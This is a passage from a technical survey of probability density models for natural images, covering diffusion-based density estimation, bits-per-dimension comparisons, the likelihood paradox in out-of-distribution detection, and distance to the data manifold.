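Wavelet coefficients also depend on one another, strongly when they are close together and less as the distance grows. Ballé, Laparra and Simoncelli (2015) found this in *Density Modeling of Images Using a Generalized Normalization Transformation* by studying pairs up to 1,024 pixels apart. To remove the dependence, they divided each filter response by the pooled activity of the others, and tuned this transformation until its outputs looked like independent Gaussian noise. Running the transformation backwards turns such noise into images, and the 16-by-16-pixel patches it produced looked much like pieces of photographs.

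A more general recipe starts from a list of statistics f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and requires their averages to match measured values. Many distributions satisfy this, and the recipe takes the one with the greatest entropy, which adds as little further structure as possible. As *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) shows, the solution always has the form

p(x) = (1/Z) · exp(−λ₁f₁(x) − λ₂f₂(x) − …)

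where the λs are weights that enforce the averages and Z is the constant that makes p integrate to 1. Several well-known texture models have this form.

These statistics suit textures because they are usually averages over all positions in the image. Averaging preserves the character of gravel, which remains gravel if the stones change places, but loses the arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth that makes a face. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the mathematician David Mumford and his students proposed many analytical models of natural images in the 1990s, but had limited success in producing samples that closely resemble natural images.

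### How each family obtains its density

Autoregressive models, such as PixelCNN, go through the image in a fixed order and predict each number from the ones before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1})

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution. Each factor is a distribution over the 256 possible values of one number, so a network can normalise it with a sum of 256 terms, and the product is then normalised too. Generation is slow because the model has to produce an image one number at a time.

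A normalizing flow uses an invertible, smooth function f that turns an image into a code of the same length D. The codes follow a simple density p_Z, usually a Gaussian, and the change-of-variables formula gives the density of the images:

p(x) = p_Z(f(x)) · |det J(x)|

Here J is the Jacobian of f, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f enlarges a small volume around x. If f doubles all lengths in a plane, it spreads the probability near x over four times the area, so the density at x is four times the density at f(x). The density that Ballé and colleagues fitted to patches is an early example of this kind of model. A general determinant takes too much computation for large images, so designers restrict f to functions whose Jacobian determinants are easy to compute. In a continuous flow, a differential equation defines the path from an image to its code, and the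 integral of a trace along that path replaces the logarithm of the determinant.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) starts from random codes z, usually shorter than the image, and a decoder that gives the probability p(x | z) of each image for each code. The density of x is then the integral of p(z)·p(x | z) over all codes, which nobody can compute for a large network. Training therefore uses a second network, the encoder, which proposes a distribution q(z | x) of codes that could have produced x. This gives a lower bound:

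log p(x) ≥ average of log p(x | z) under q − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the proposed codes reproduce the image well. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. Here it penalises codes that would be unusual under p(z). The bound is exact if q is the true distribution of codes given x, but its value alone is not enough to determine how large the gap is.

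Energy models have the fewest restrictions, because any network can supply the energy function U(x). The density is e^(−U(x))/Z, where Z is again a sum over all images and so remains unknown. Comparing two images doesn't require Z, because it cancels in the ratio of their densities, p(x)/p(y) = e^(U(y)−U(x)).

A generative adversarial network (GAN), such as BigGAN, trains a generator against a classifier that tries to tell generated images from real ones, and neither network computes the probability of an image. BigGAN generates each picture of a given class from only 128 random numbers, so its pictures of that class have no volume in the 49,152-dimensional pixel space. Any density over that space would have to be zero outside this set of pictures and infinite on it.

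The same mismatch also affects the families that do have densities. Suppose the data lie on a line in a plane, and a model spreads its probability over a strip of width w around the line. The model's density on the line is proportional to 1/w, so narrowing the strip raises the probability of the data without limit, even if the model puts the probability in the wrong places along the line. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues call this manifold overfitting. They also prove that no training method can fully avoid it, because any sequence of ordinary densities that approaches a distribution on a set of zero volume must grow without bound near the set and get arbitrarily close to zero almost everywhere else. Adding noise to the data gives even a thin set thickness in every direction, and also provides another way to avoid the sum over all images.

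### What a denoiser reveals about the density

Let x be a photograph and y the same photograph with Gaussian noise of variance t added to every pixel. If g is the density of the noise, the density of noisy images is

p(y, t) = ∫ p(x) · g(y − x) dx

A small change in y affects only g, and the gradient of g(y − x) with respect to y is g(y − x)·(x − y)/t. Therefore

∇p(y, t) = ∫ p(x) · g(y − x) · (x − y)/t dx

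Dividing both sides by p(y, t) turns the left side into the gradient of log p(y, t). On the right, p(x)·g(y − x)/p(y, t) is the probability density of the clean image x given the noisy image y. The average of x under this density is what an ideal denoiser returns, x̂(y), so

∇ log p(y, t) = (x̂(y) − y) / t

The Miyasawa-Tweedie formula equates the correction that an ideal denoiser makes to a noisy image with t times the score. To train a denoiser, researchers add noise to photographs and minimise the squared error of a network's reconstructions, so they can learn the score without computing any probabilities. This is called denoising score matching. Score matching in general means fitting the gradient of a model's log-probability to that of the data. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the constant Z does not affect this gradient, because log Z is the same for every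 image and so has zero gradient.

A diffusion model learns such a denoiser at every noise level, and together these denoisers determine a density. One way to extract it uses the effective dimension d_eff(x, t) from the previous section, which is the ideal denoiser's squared error divided by t. For a very large final noise variance T,

log p(x) = ½ ∫ (D − d_eff(x, t)) dt/t − (D/2) · log(2πeT)

with the integral running from 0 to T. An image is probable if a denoiser can remove most of the noise from it at many noise levels. A trained denoiser makes larger errors than the ideal one, so on average it gives a log-probability that is too low. Another way treats the diffusion model as a continuous flow and integrates a trace. The two results coincide only if the network's scores at different noise levels are consistent with each other, which in practice they are not quite.

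Both calculations are slow. Guth and colleagues estimate that computing the log-probabilities of 50,000 images with an ordinary score network would take at least 3 hours and 20 minutes on one processor, even with only 100 noise levels and 10 noise samples per level. They wanted a network that returns the log-probability directly.

### Matching two derivatives

The obvious approach is to train a network U(y, t) so that its gradient matches the score. In principle, one can then compare the probabilities of two images by adding up the gradient along a path between them. *Constant-Target Energy Matching* (2026) proves, for a related method, that matching local differences determines the log-density only up to a separate constant for each connected region. In practice, a region with almost no data between two dense regions has the same effect as a true gap.

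Guth and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial density in 1,000 dimensions, an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred on zero with standard deviations 1 and 4. In so many dimensions, nearly all draws from a Gaussian lie close to a sphere, and here the spheres have radii of about 32 and 126. A network trained on 100,000 draws learned the score accurately near both spheres but had no data between them. Its estimate of the difference in probability density between the two spheres was therefore wrong, and would have changed with a different random starting point. Training at many noise levels did not help.

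Their remedy uses the noise level as an extra direction. As the noise grows, separate regions spread and merge, so one can get from one to the other without crossing empty space: move up to high noise, across, and back down. This requires knowing how the log-probability changes with t as well as with y. Repeating the derivation above, but differentiating the noise density with respect to t, gives

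∂ log p(y, t)/∂t = (average of ‖y − x‖² given y − D·t) / (2t²)

The noise has an expected squared length of D·t. If y's squared distance from the clean images that could have produced it exceeds this, stronger noise would make y more probable, so the derivative is positive.

Dual score matching trains a single network on both derivatives. Each training example is a random draw of a photograph x, a noise level t and a noisy image y. The gradient of the network's output with respect to y should predict the noise in y, and the derivative of the output with respect to t should predict the squared length of that noise, each suitably scaled. The loss is the sum of the two squared errors. Training doesn't require computing the conditional averages in the formulas, because the prediction that minimises the expected squared error is the conditional average.

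The density is still known only up to one constant, which can be set using the noisiest images. Guth and colleagues train with noise variances up to 1,000 on pixel values between 0 and 1. At a variance of 1,000, the photograph has little effect on the noisy image y, which is practically a draw from a Gaussian with average log-probability −(D/2)·log(2πe·1000). Shifting the network's output to match this average at the highest noise level also normalises it at every other level, because matching the derivative with respect to the noise variance t keeps the total probability constant. The method recovered the true log-density of the two Gaussians.

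The network also denoises photographs about as well as a standard one, and slightly better at all but the lowest noise levels. It takes almost four times as long to train as a standard network, but computes the log-probabilities of 50,000 images in 12 seconds. Guth and colleagues have no theorem showing that a small loss implies an accurate density, and training does not constrain the network far from the data. This matters for judging altered or artificial images, which may lie in that region.

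### Two models trained on different photographs

A density fitted to so few examples might depend on which photographs were in the training set. To test this, Guth and colleagues split ImageNet, reduced to colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, into two non-overlapping halves. They trained one model on N images from each half, then compared both models' values for the log-probability of each of the 2N images. The values differed widely when N was small. The differences shrank as N grew, and at N = 100,000 the two values for each image were nearly equal. High-probability images needed the most data for the values to converge.

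Two densities can be "nearly the same" relative to the enormous range of densities and still differ by a large factor. Guth and colleagues put the remaining error at about 0.1 decibels per dimension, where 10 decibels per dimension means a factor of 10 for every dimension, or 10^D in all. For a grey image with D = 4,096, an error of 0.1 decibels per dimension is a factor of about 10^41 in density. Typical differences between photographs are a hundred times larger on the logarithmic scale, so the error doesn't change the ranking of most pairs.

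The agreement between the two models shows that the result depends little on which photographs were used for training. The models could still share an error, because they have the same architecture and training method. Evidence about such an error comes from artificial densities with known values and from the probabilities the models assign to new photographs.

### How probable photographs are

The grey-scale model that Guth and colleagues used to measure effective dimensions also gives log-probabilities for the 50,000 ImageNet test photographs. Their average log-density was 11.4 decibels per dimension, on a scale where a uniform distribution over all arrays scores 0. If the density is roughly constant within each step of brightness, this corresponds to about 10^5,180 images out of the 10^9,860 possible. This effective count is the number of equally probable images that would have the same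 entropy. By this measure, photographs occupy about one part in 10^4,680 of pixel space, but they are still so numerous that any collection can contain only a minute fraction of them.

The test photographs are far from equally probable, however, as their densities span 34.4 decibels per dimension, a ratio of about 10^14,000. Under a simple model such as a Gaussian with the power spectrum of photographs, an image's log-probability is a sum of thousands of independent terms, so by the law of large numbers the total is almost the same for every draw. Among 50,000 draws from any Gaussian with D = 4,096, the highest and lowest densities would differ by a factor of less than 10^200. The measured spread therefore rules out such models, as well as models in which all wavelet coefficients are independent. Sparsity still explains a good part of the variation, as photographs with fewer large wavelet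 coefficients tend to have higher density.

The log-probabilities approximately follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve best known for describing the largest of many independent values. Here its long tail consists of high-probability images. Guth and colleagues found similar shapes for faces and CIFAR-10, with some outliers. They have no explanation for these shapes.

A collection of 50,000 photographs can contain images whose densities differ by a factor of 10^14,000 because the low-density images come from a much larger volume. Density is probability per unit of volume, so the chance of drawing an image from some region is the density there multiplied by the region's volume. In the mixture of two Gaussians, half of the draws come from each, although typical points of the wider one have a density lower by a factor of 4^1000, or about 10^602, because they occupy a correspondingly larger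 volume. Similarly, a sparse photograph has few plausible near variants, so each gets a large share of the probability, while a photograph of gravel has so many that each gets a tiny share. To offset a density ratio of 10^14,000, the region around the gravel must be about 2,750 times as wide in each of the 4,096 dimensions, if the difference is spread evenly among them.

Volume affects density so strongly that densities contain little usable information about how common a kind of picture is. Doubling the number of gravel pictures would double their density, but this change is negligible compared with a factor of 10^41. Guth and colleagues calculate that estimating frequencies to within 10% would require an accuracy of about 0.0002 decibels per dimension, about 500 times better than they achieved.

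### Bits per dimension

Researchers compare density models by the probability that they give to photographs outside the training set. The usual unit is bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −(average of log₂ P(x)) / D

where P(x) is the probability of the image as a file with 256 levels per number. Lower is better. A model that treats all arrays as equally probable scores 8, the number of bits in which a file stores each value. By a standard result of information theory, the score is also the file size that an ideal compression program based on the model would achieve. At 3.36 bits per dimension, a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels would shrink from 12,288 bytes to about 5,160.

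Guth and colleagues collected published scores for ImageNet at this size. *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (Yu, OuYang and colleagues, 2026) added its own method, stNCE, to the list.

| Model | Family | Kind of figure | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | normalizing flow | normalised | 3.81 |
| PixelCNN | autoregressive | normalised | 3.57 |
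| I-DDPM | diffusion | upper bound | 3.54 |
| VDM | diffusion | upper bound | 3.40 |
| Dual score matching | energy | estimate | 3.36 |
| Flow matching | continuous flow | normalised | 3.31 |
| TarFlow | normalizing flow | normalised | 2.99 |
| stNCE with a denoising loss | energy | estimate | 2.94 |

The scores in the table span less than 0.9 bits, and differences in convention can account for more than half of that. The dataset has two versions. The newer one smooths the photographs before shrinking them, which makes them easier to predict and lowers scores by about 0.3 bits. Mirroring the training images, as some projects did, also shifts the result.

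Scores also depend on the convention for converting a continuous density into the probability of a file. Guth and colleagues treat the density as constant within each brightness level, which adds 8 bits to the continuous score. Others add random noise of up to one level to the images, partly because a continuous density could otherwise grow without limit at the 256 allowed values. This is another case of manifold overfitting. These choices change the score by 0.1 to 0.5 bits. Reported scores for models that work with whole numbers from the start have been more than 2 bits lower.

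A flow's score is exact for that model, while a diffusion model's is often an upper bound. Even for a single diffusion model, different ways of computing the probability can give scores up to half a bit per dimension apart. For an image with 12,288 dimensions, a half-bit difference amounts to a factor of about 10^1,850 in probability.

The comparison between dual score matching and stNCE avoids most of these problems, because both methods use the same dataset, mirroring and conversion. But both figures are estimates from models that are only approximately normalised. If a network's total probability is slightly more than 1, its score looks better than it should. Part of the 0.42-bit gain could come from this.

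### Extensions from 2026

Yu and colleagues estimate density by taking a noisy image and its noise level, altering both slightly, and training a classifier to tell the original from the altered version. The best possible classifier's output depends on the difference in log-density between the two, so the network learns that difference. When the alteration combines a vanishingly small amount of random noise with a change of noise level, the method becomes dual score matching. Larger alterations of this sort tend to push images into regions where there is no data. The stNCE version instead adds noise when the noise level goes up and partly denoises when it goes down, so both versions remain plausible noisy images.

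They tested this on an artificial density built around 100 handwritten digits, for which the true values are known. On one measure of error, dual score matching scored 3.7 and stNCE 4.8. Methods that learn only from changes in the image or only from changes in noise level scored between 12 and 17, although they too trained across all noise levels. This independently supports learning from both kinds of change. It also qualifies the result on ImageNet, because dual score matching, the older method, was more accurate where accuracy could be checked, though stNCE took about half as long per training step.

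Guth and colleagues found sparse scenes at the top and dense textures at the bottom, whereas Yu and colleagues report sharper images at the top and blurrier ones with regular geometric patterns at the bottom. Yu and colleagues regard their result as consistent with the earlier finding, but a sharp picture can be full of texture, so the two models may well rank some photographs differently.

Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems*, extend dual score matching to noise that varies across the image or is correlated between pixels. Blurred images and images with missing parts are equivalent to images with such noise, so one network can give normalised probabilities for many kinds of damage. In one test, they added noise to a central square of an image, then accurately estimated the square's size and the noise's strength by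 finding the values that the network made most probable. A network trained without the second derivative failed this test because its values for different kinds of noise had no common scale.

Choi and colleagues use the density of Guth and colleagues to study artificial training images. They replace each image's log-probability with its rank among real photographs, then measure how far a collection's ranks are from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 0.5. They repeated the measurement on nine collections with a normalizing flow and with the bound from a diffusion model. Both put the collections in nearly the same order as the original density did (rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is some evidence that the density is not peculiar to one method, though it concerns whole collections, not single images.

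They also measured images generated from the older statistics. Images that reproduce only the power spectrum of photographs scored 0.314, and images from a wavelet model scored 0.172. Images that combine the two with colour statistics scored 0.049, so they have almost the same spread of log-probabilities as real photographs, although nothing in the method describes an object.

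## Why a high probability does not make an image realistic

An image can have a high density under a model without being realistic. High density is different from both typicality and membership of the support. A point is typical if it lies in the region where nearly all samples fall, and a point can belong to the support without being typical. Even the point with the highest density can be far from nearly all samples.

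### The centre of a Gaussian

Suppose that each of the 3,072 numbers in an array of the CIFAR-10 size is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At distance r from the centre, the log-density is

log p(x) = −(D/2) · log(2π) − r²/2

The density of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is highest at the centre, where the distance r is 0. But r² is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so for nearly every sample it is close to 3,072, and r is close to 55. Samples hardly ever land closer than 53 or farther out than 58. The log-density at their usual radius is 1,536 nats lower than at the centre (a nat is one unit of the natural logarithm), so the density is lower by a factor of about 10^667. Samples still land there because the shell at that radius has so much more volume than a small ball around the centre. Both places are in the support, since a Gaussian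 has positive density everywhere.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, explain how this example led researchers to test for typicality instead of density. The test comes from information theory. Let H be the entropy of the distribution, which is minus its average log-density. A group of N samples is typical if

|H + (1/N) · Σ log p(xₙ)| ≤ ε

for some chosen tolerance ε. One can also apply the test to a single point, with N = 1. Among single samples from the Gaussian, the log-density has a standard deviation of about 39 nats. The centre is 1,536 nats above the average, or 39 standard deviations, so it fails.

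The photographic counterpart of the centre is a plain grey image. On their histogram of ImageNet photographs, Guth and colleagues marked the densities of a plain grey image, several example photographs and an array of static. The grey image has a higher density than any of the example photographs, and the static has a lower density than all of them. A camera can record plain grey, for instance in thick fog, so such an image may well belong to the support, but it is hardly a typical photograph.

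The typicality test works less well here than for the Gaussian, because the log-densities of the ImageNet test photographs span about 32,000 nats, and a tolerance wide enough to accept most of them excludes very little. Static can pass even with no tolerance. Gradually fading an array of static into plain grey raises its log-density from below that of the photographs to above it, so at some point the faint static matches their average exactly and passes the test.

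### House numbers in a model of animals and vehicles

Researchers had hoped to use densities to recognise out-of-distribution images, meaning images from a different source than the training set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on one collection of images and computed the likelihood (the density that a model gives to data) of images from another. The collections included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and FashionMNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothes.

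| Glow trained on | Images tested | Bits per dimension (lower means more probable) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test set | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | constant images | 0.589 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST test set | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

The model trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 assigned a far higher probability to house numbers than to new pictures of animals and vehicles. The gap of 1.075 bits in each of 3,072 dimensions amounts to a factor of about 10^994. The whole histogram for the house numbers is shifted towards higher likelihood, so outliers do not explain the gap. PixelCNN and a VAE behaved the same way, as did Glow when trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models left the gap almost unchanged. However, a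 Glow model trained on house numbers does not assign a higher probability to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

House numbers are photographs too, so a model of natural images in general should assign them high probability. The SVHN result therefore shows only that high likelihood does not indicate resemblance to the training set. The constant images are stronger evidence that a probable image need not be realistic, because they were the most probable of all the images tested and no one would mistake them for photographs of animals or vehicles.

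### The most probable pictures

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest probability, rather than testing hand-picked examples such as constant images. Their sampler removes noise in the ordinary way down to a chosen level, then follows a deterministic equation towards the most probable clean image given the remaining noisy image. The equation finds this image exactly only if the data are Gaussian, but it also works well as an approximation. On CIFAR-10, at each noise level they tried, its result was more probable than all 512 ordinary samples that started from the same noisy image.

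The pictures it finds are not realistic. They are blank when the switch comes at a high noise level, look like cartoons at a moderate level, and are blurred at a low level. The training sets contained no cartoons. Karczewski and colleagues also blurred each of 192 photographs of faces at six strengths. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more.

Ordinary samplers never return smooth images of very high density, for the same reason that draws from a Gaussian never land at its centre. An optimiser can reach them because it moves towards higher scores. If the search for a counterfactual rewarded high density, it could improve its score by smoothing away the photograph's detail.

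### Why simple images score so high

Nalisnick and colleagues looked for the cause in contrast. They studied a version of Glow whose volume factor is the same for every image, and approximated its log-density around the mean image, which is roughly the same for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. If q is the new collection and p* the training distribution, the difference between their average log-densities is then about

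½ · Tr[ C · (Σ_q − Σ_p*) ]

where C is the matrix of second derivatives of the model's log-density at the mean, the Σs are the covariances of the two collections, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. For this kind of flow with Gaussian codes, the second derivatives that matter are negative whatever the network has learned, so a collection with smaller variance gets a higher likelihood. SVHN has the smaller variance in all three colours (49.6 against 61.9, 52.7 against 59.2, and 53.6 against 68.1, each summed over the pixels). In their phrase, it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. As the formula predicts, moving the pixels of any image towards mid-grey raised its likelihood. The formula also explains why the effect runs in only one direction. But it considers nothing except means and variances, and a cartoon can have plenty of contrast.

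Another explanation is complexity. An ideal compression program gives short codes to probable images, so simple images should be probable. Karczewski and colleagues found a correlation of 97% between a model's log-likelihood for faces and the amount of information in the image, measured by the size of the compressed PNG file. However, six in every seven of the 1,344 images were blurred copies, and strong blur shrinks the file and raises the likelihood, which by itself would produce a high correlation. The link between sparsity and density that Guth and colleagues found in unaltered photographs is better evidence, though it leaves much of the variation unexplained.

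Other researchers blame low-level features. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which flows relied on fine local detail and correlations between neighbouring pixels. These patterns are much the same in pictures of house numbers and dogs, so a model that has learned them can predict either kind of image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet often accurately restored noisy close-ups of textures, which it had never trained on. The model's likelihood score is based on denoising error, so it could not identify these images as unfamiliar.

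None of this explains why a model that assigns higher likelihoods to house numbers than to its training images never generates house numbers. Kamkari and colleagues found that a flow trained on pictures of clothes gave notably lower likelihoods to its own samples, which resembled those pictures, than to digits, which were not in its training data. They explain this by volume, since a region of high density can be too small to hold much probability, and illustrate it with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. One component represents the training data and is roughly a sheet, with width σ in two directions and a tiny width ε in the third. The other represents simpler images and is roughly a thread, with width σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The thread has only a very small share δ of the probability, but its density at the centre is higher than the sheet's whenever ε is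 less than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = one in a million and ε = one in a billion, the thread is a thousand times as dense as the sheet at the centre, yet only about one in a million samples comes from it.

This also explains why the effect favours simple images. A high density over a region of many dimensions would require a large share of the probability, and the model would then generate such images. Over a region of few dimensions, a high density requires almost no probability. Training does little to prevent this, because moving a share δ of the probability away from the data lowers the data's average log-likelihood by at most −log(1 − δ), which is a millionth of a nat when δ is one in a million. Even a model that puts 99% of its probability on static loses no more than 4.6 nats, or about 0.002 bits per dimension at the CIFAR-10 size, so a good score in bits per dimension does not guarantee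 good samples either.

Volume explains how the density can be high, but not why it is high for images of house numbers rather than for some other set of arrays. Kamkari and colleagues attribute this to the low-level features, and the two explanations complement each other.

Researchers still disagree about whether the models are wrong at all. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports that critics of the typicality explanation attribute the failures to errors in estimating the density. If CIFAR-10 and SVHN have no images in common, the true density of CIFAR-10 is zero at every SVHN house number, and any positive value is an error. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even perfect estimation would not solve the problem, because adding any amount of Gaussian noise to the images makes the true density positive everywhere.

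### The same images in other coordinates

Their main argument for this view is that density depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose x is a number between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so that 0.9 has nine times the density of 0.1. If we record z = x² instead, a short interval of length dx around x becomes an interval of length 2x·dx with the same probability, so the density of z is 2x/(2x) = 1 everywhere. If we record x⁴, the density becomes 2x/(4x³) = 1/(2x²) and the order reverses, with the value that was 0.1 now having 81 times the density of the value that was 0.9.

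Re-encoding real pictures can also change their relative densities. Image files usually store brightness on a curved scale, and squaring the stored values gives roughly the amount of light. For a uniform dark image with every value at 0.1 and a uniform bright one at 0.9, both of the CIFAR-10 size, squaring changes the ratio of their densities by a factor of 9 for every dimension, or about 10^2,931 in all, even though both versions of each file describe the same light. The change is 9.5 decibels per dimension, more than a quarter of the whole range that Guth and colleagues found among photographs.

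Le Lan and Dinh prove that the problem is general. If the density is positive throughout a convex region, some continuous, invertible change of coordinates makes it uniform, and density scoring and the typicality test then both accept every point. Other changes of coordinates can give the points almost any densities. Requiring coordinates in which the data follow a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian, doesn't solve the problem, because in two or more dimensions a change of coordinates can exchange the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

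The argument assumes that whether an observation is anomalous depends on the thing observed, so with unlimited data a test should give the same answer in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh also give an example in pixel values, which answers the objection that the changes of coordinates in the proofs are contrived and that everyone could agree to use pixel values. They generated 15,625 coloured pixels, nearly all in near-black shades, with a few white ones and even fewer in one particular dark grey. To a viewer, the white pixels look anomalous. But the near-black shades occupy a thousand times the volume of the white ones, so the two groups have the same density even though near-black pixels are far more common. Only the dark grey has a lower density, and both tests flag it as anomalous.

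Fixing the coordinates therefore makes the ranking definite, but does not make it a ranking of realism. A change of coordinates keeps the same images in the support and only gives them new coordinates. It also preserves the ratio of two densities at the same point, because it multiplies both densities by the same factor.

### Right surface, wrong distribution

A model can also achieve a high likelihood while distributing images wrongly along the surface they lie on, a failure called manifold overfitting. Suppose the data lie on a line segment in a plane, with 90% in the left half and 10% in the right. One model has these proportions right and spreads its probability over a narrow strip around the segment. A second model has the proportions reversed. If the strips are equally wide, the second model's average log-density on the data is lower by 0.8·log 9, or about 1.76 nats. But narrowing the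 second model's strip raises its density on the data, and its likelihood exceeds the first model's once its strip is less than 17% as wide. The likelihood keeps rising as the strip narrows further, even though 90% of the model's samples still fall in the half that holds only 10% of the data. Thinness has a much larger effect in pixel space. If 3,000 directions lead off the surface, a model gains the same 1.76 nats by being 0.06% thinner in each.

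A model without such errors still has a related problem. A rule that Leung and colleagues proved for curved manifolds implies that halving a very faint added noise multiplies the density on a surface of dimension d by about 2^(D − d). Suppose that 99.9% of images lie on a surface of dimension 40 and the rest on one of dimension 10. Each halving then multiplies the density on the 10-dimensional surface, relative to the 40-dimensional one, by 2^30, or about a billion. The ranking soon depends only on dimension, even though one kind of image is a thousand times as common as the other. In real photographs, camera noise and rounding stop this growth, but only after density has ceased to reflect how common an image is.

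### Corrected scores

Most of the proposed repairs keep the trained model and replace the likelihood with another score. Li and colleagues explain why some replacement is necessary. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image x comes from another source are proportional to

p(x | other source) / p(x)

and a model of the training set supplies only the denominator. In their one-dimensional example, familiar data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar data from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The perfect density model of the familiar data gives the unfamiliar member of a random pair the lower density about 86% of the time. A model whose mean is far off to the left, and which therefore describes the familiar data terribly, does so 92% of the time, because it ranks points by how far to the right they lie. The conflict also appears with images. Among flows trained on celebrity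 faces, those that fitted the faces best were not the best at detecting CIFAR-10 pictures, and beyond a certain point detection got worse as the fit improved.

Likelihood ratios use a second, "background" density as the missing numerator. Le Lan and Dinh consider them more promising than plain densities because ratios do not depend on the choice of coordinates. They also point out that scoring by plain density is itself such a ratio, with a uniform background. However, choosing a background requires guessing what unfamiliar images look like, and a ratio that works for one kind of unfamiliar image may fail for another.

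Complexity corrections score an image by how many bits the model saves compared with an ordinary compression program, so a blank image no longer scores well merely because it is easy to describe. But if likelihood and file size are as closely related as Karczewski and colleagues found, subtracting one from the other removes most of the signal, and the score depends on a small remainder.

Typicality tests reject the centre of the Gaussian, but Li and colleagues object that this depends on what one measures. A point at the centre is extremely unusual in its distance from the centre, but ordinary in the average of its coordinates, which is close to zero for nearly every sample. By that average, a point on the shell whose coordinates all equal 1 is extremely unusual. The definition of typicality based on log-density selects distance as the measure, but it relies on the density, which depends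 on the coordinate system.

Kamkari and colleagues combine the density with the local intrinsic dimension, both of which they estimate from the trained model. Their test accepts an image only if both are high, because a region with high density but low dimension may contain almost no probability. In their experiments with flows and diffusion models, the test matched or outperformed the best earlier methods that used the same models. It suits the standard benchmarks, where the unfamiliar images are often the simpler ones. Real photographs of a small object on a blank background are harder to classify, because they also have a high density and a low dimension, like the images that the test should reject.

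No repair has become a general solution. Li and colleagues report that the diffusion model that failed on textures did reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, so success in one comparison does not reliably predict success in another. They conclude that a detector needs a coarser description of images that keeps only the differences that matter to the user. For example, if a model has learned the frequencies of 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with dogs and cats equally common, it will rate any dog as a hundred times less probable than any cat, which does not help it detect an aeroplane. But choosing the right description requires knowing in advance what should count as unfamiliar.

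*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) still addresses the failure that Nalisnick and colleagues described in flows. *The Signal in the Noise* converts an image back into the noise from which a continuous flow would generate it, then tests whether that noise looks like a set of independent Gaussian draws. An image whose noise is all zeros would have the highest density in the noise space but would fail this test. The test therefore examines more than a single likelihood, although the exchange of points that Le Lan and Dinh describe is also possible in the noise space.

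*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises earlier fixes for basing each decision on only one or a few numbers. It uses a probabilistic circuit, a model that builds a complicated distribution from sums and products of simple ones, and keeps the likelihood at every node. The method judges batches of images, which provide much more evidence than the single image usually available in a counterfactual explanation.

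## The distance from an image to the set of real images

The density of an image depends on how files store brightness, but the set of real images contains the same images in any encoding. Distance from that set is therefore an attractive alternative to probability. Let K be a set of points in pixel space, such as a data manifold. The distance from an image x to K is

dist(x, K) = the smallest value of ‖x − x₀‖ over all x₀ in K

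where ‖x − x₀‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between pixel values. The point of K that attains this minimum is the nearest point, or projection, of x. (Some proposed defences of classifiers replace every input with its projection.) Images in K have distance zero in any encoding, although the size of a positive distance still depends on how the pixel values represent light.

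An image can have several nearest points in K. In the plane, a point at distance r from the centre of a circle of radius 1 is at distance |r − 1| from the circle, and its nearest point lies in the same direction from the centre. The centre is at distance 1 from every point of the circle, so all of them are nearest points. The medial axis, or cut-locus, of K is the set of points with more than one nearest point in K. The reach of K is the distance between K and its medial axis. Any point closer to K than the reach has exactly one nearest point, but a point farther away may have several. The circle's medial axis is its centre, and its reach is 1.

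The reach is small where K bends sharply or where two parts of it come close together. An ellipse 4 units long and 2 units wide has a reach of only 0.5, because its medial axis is a segment of the long axis that ends half a unit from each tip. For smooth surfaces, Koulakis and Seibold use an equivalent formula:

reach = the smallest value of ‖p − q‖² / (2 × the distance from q to the tangent space at p)

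over all pairs of different points p and q on the surface. A single pair can determine the result, so the reach is hard to estimate from examples. When a sharp bend determines it, the guarantee that Koulakis and Seibold cite is that the error in 1/reach falls as n^(−2/(3d−1)) with n examples. At this rate, halving the error takes 45 times as many examples if d = 4 and about 760 million times as many if d = 20. Nobody knows the reach of the set of photographs, or whether it is a surface that has one.

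Pictures can also lie on a medial axis. For example, the set might be all dSprites images of a heart of one size and angle, in any position. A picture of two hearts side by side, each at half brightness, is equally far from the image with only the left heart and the image with only the right one, and no other image in the set is closer.

### Estimating the distance from examples

Nobody has the set K of all real images, so every practical method replaces it with something that a computer can search.

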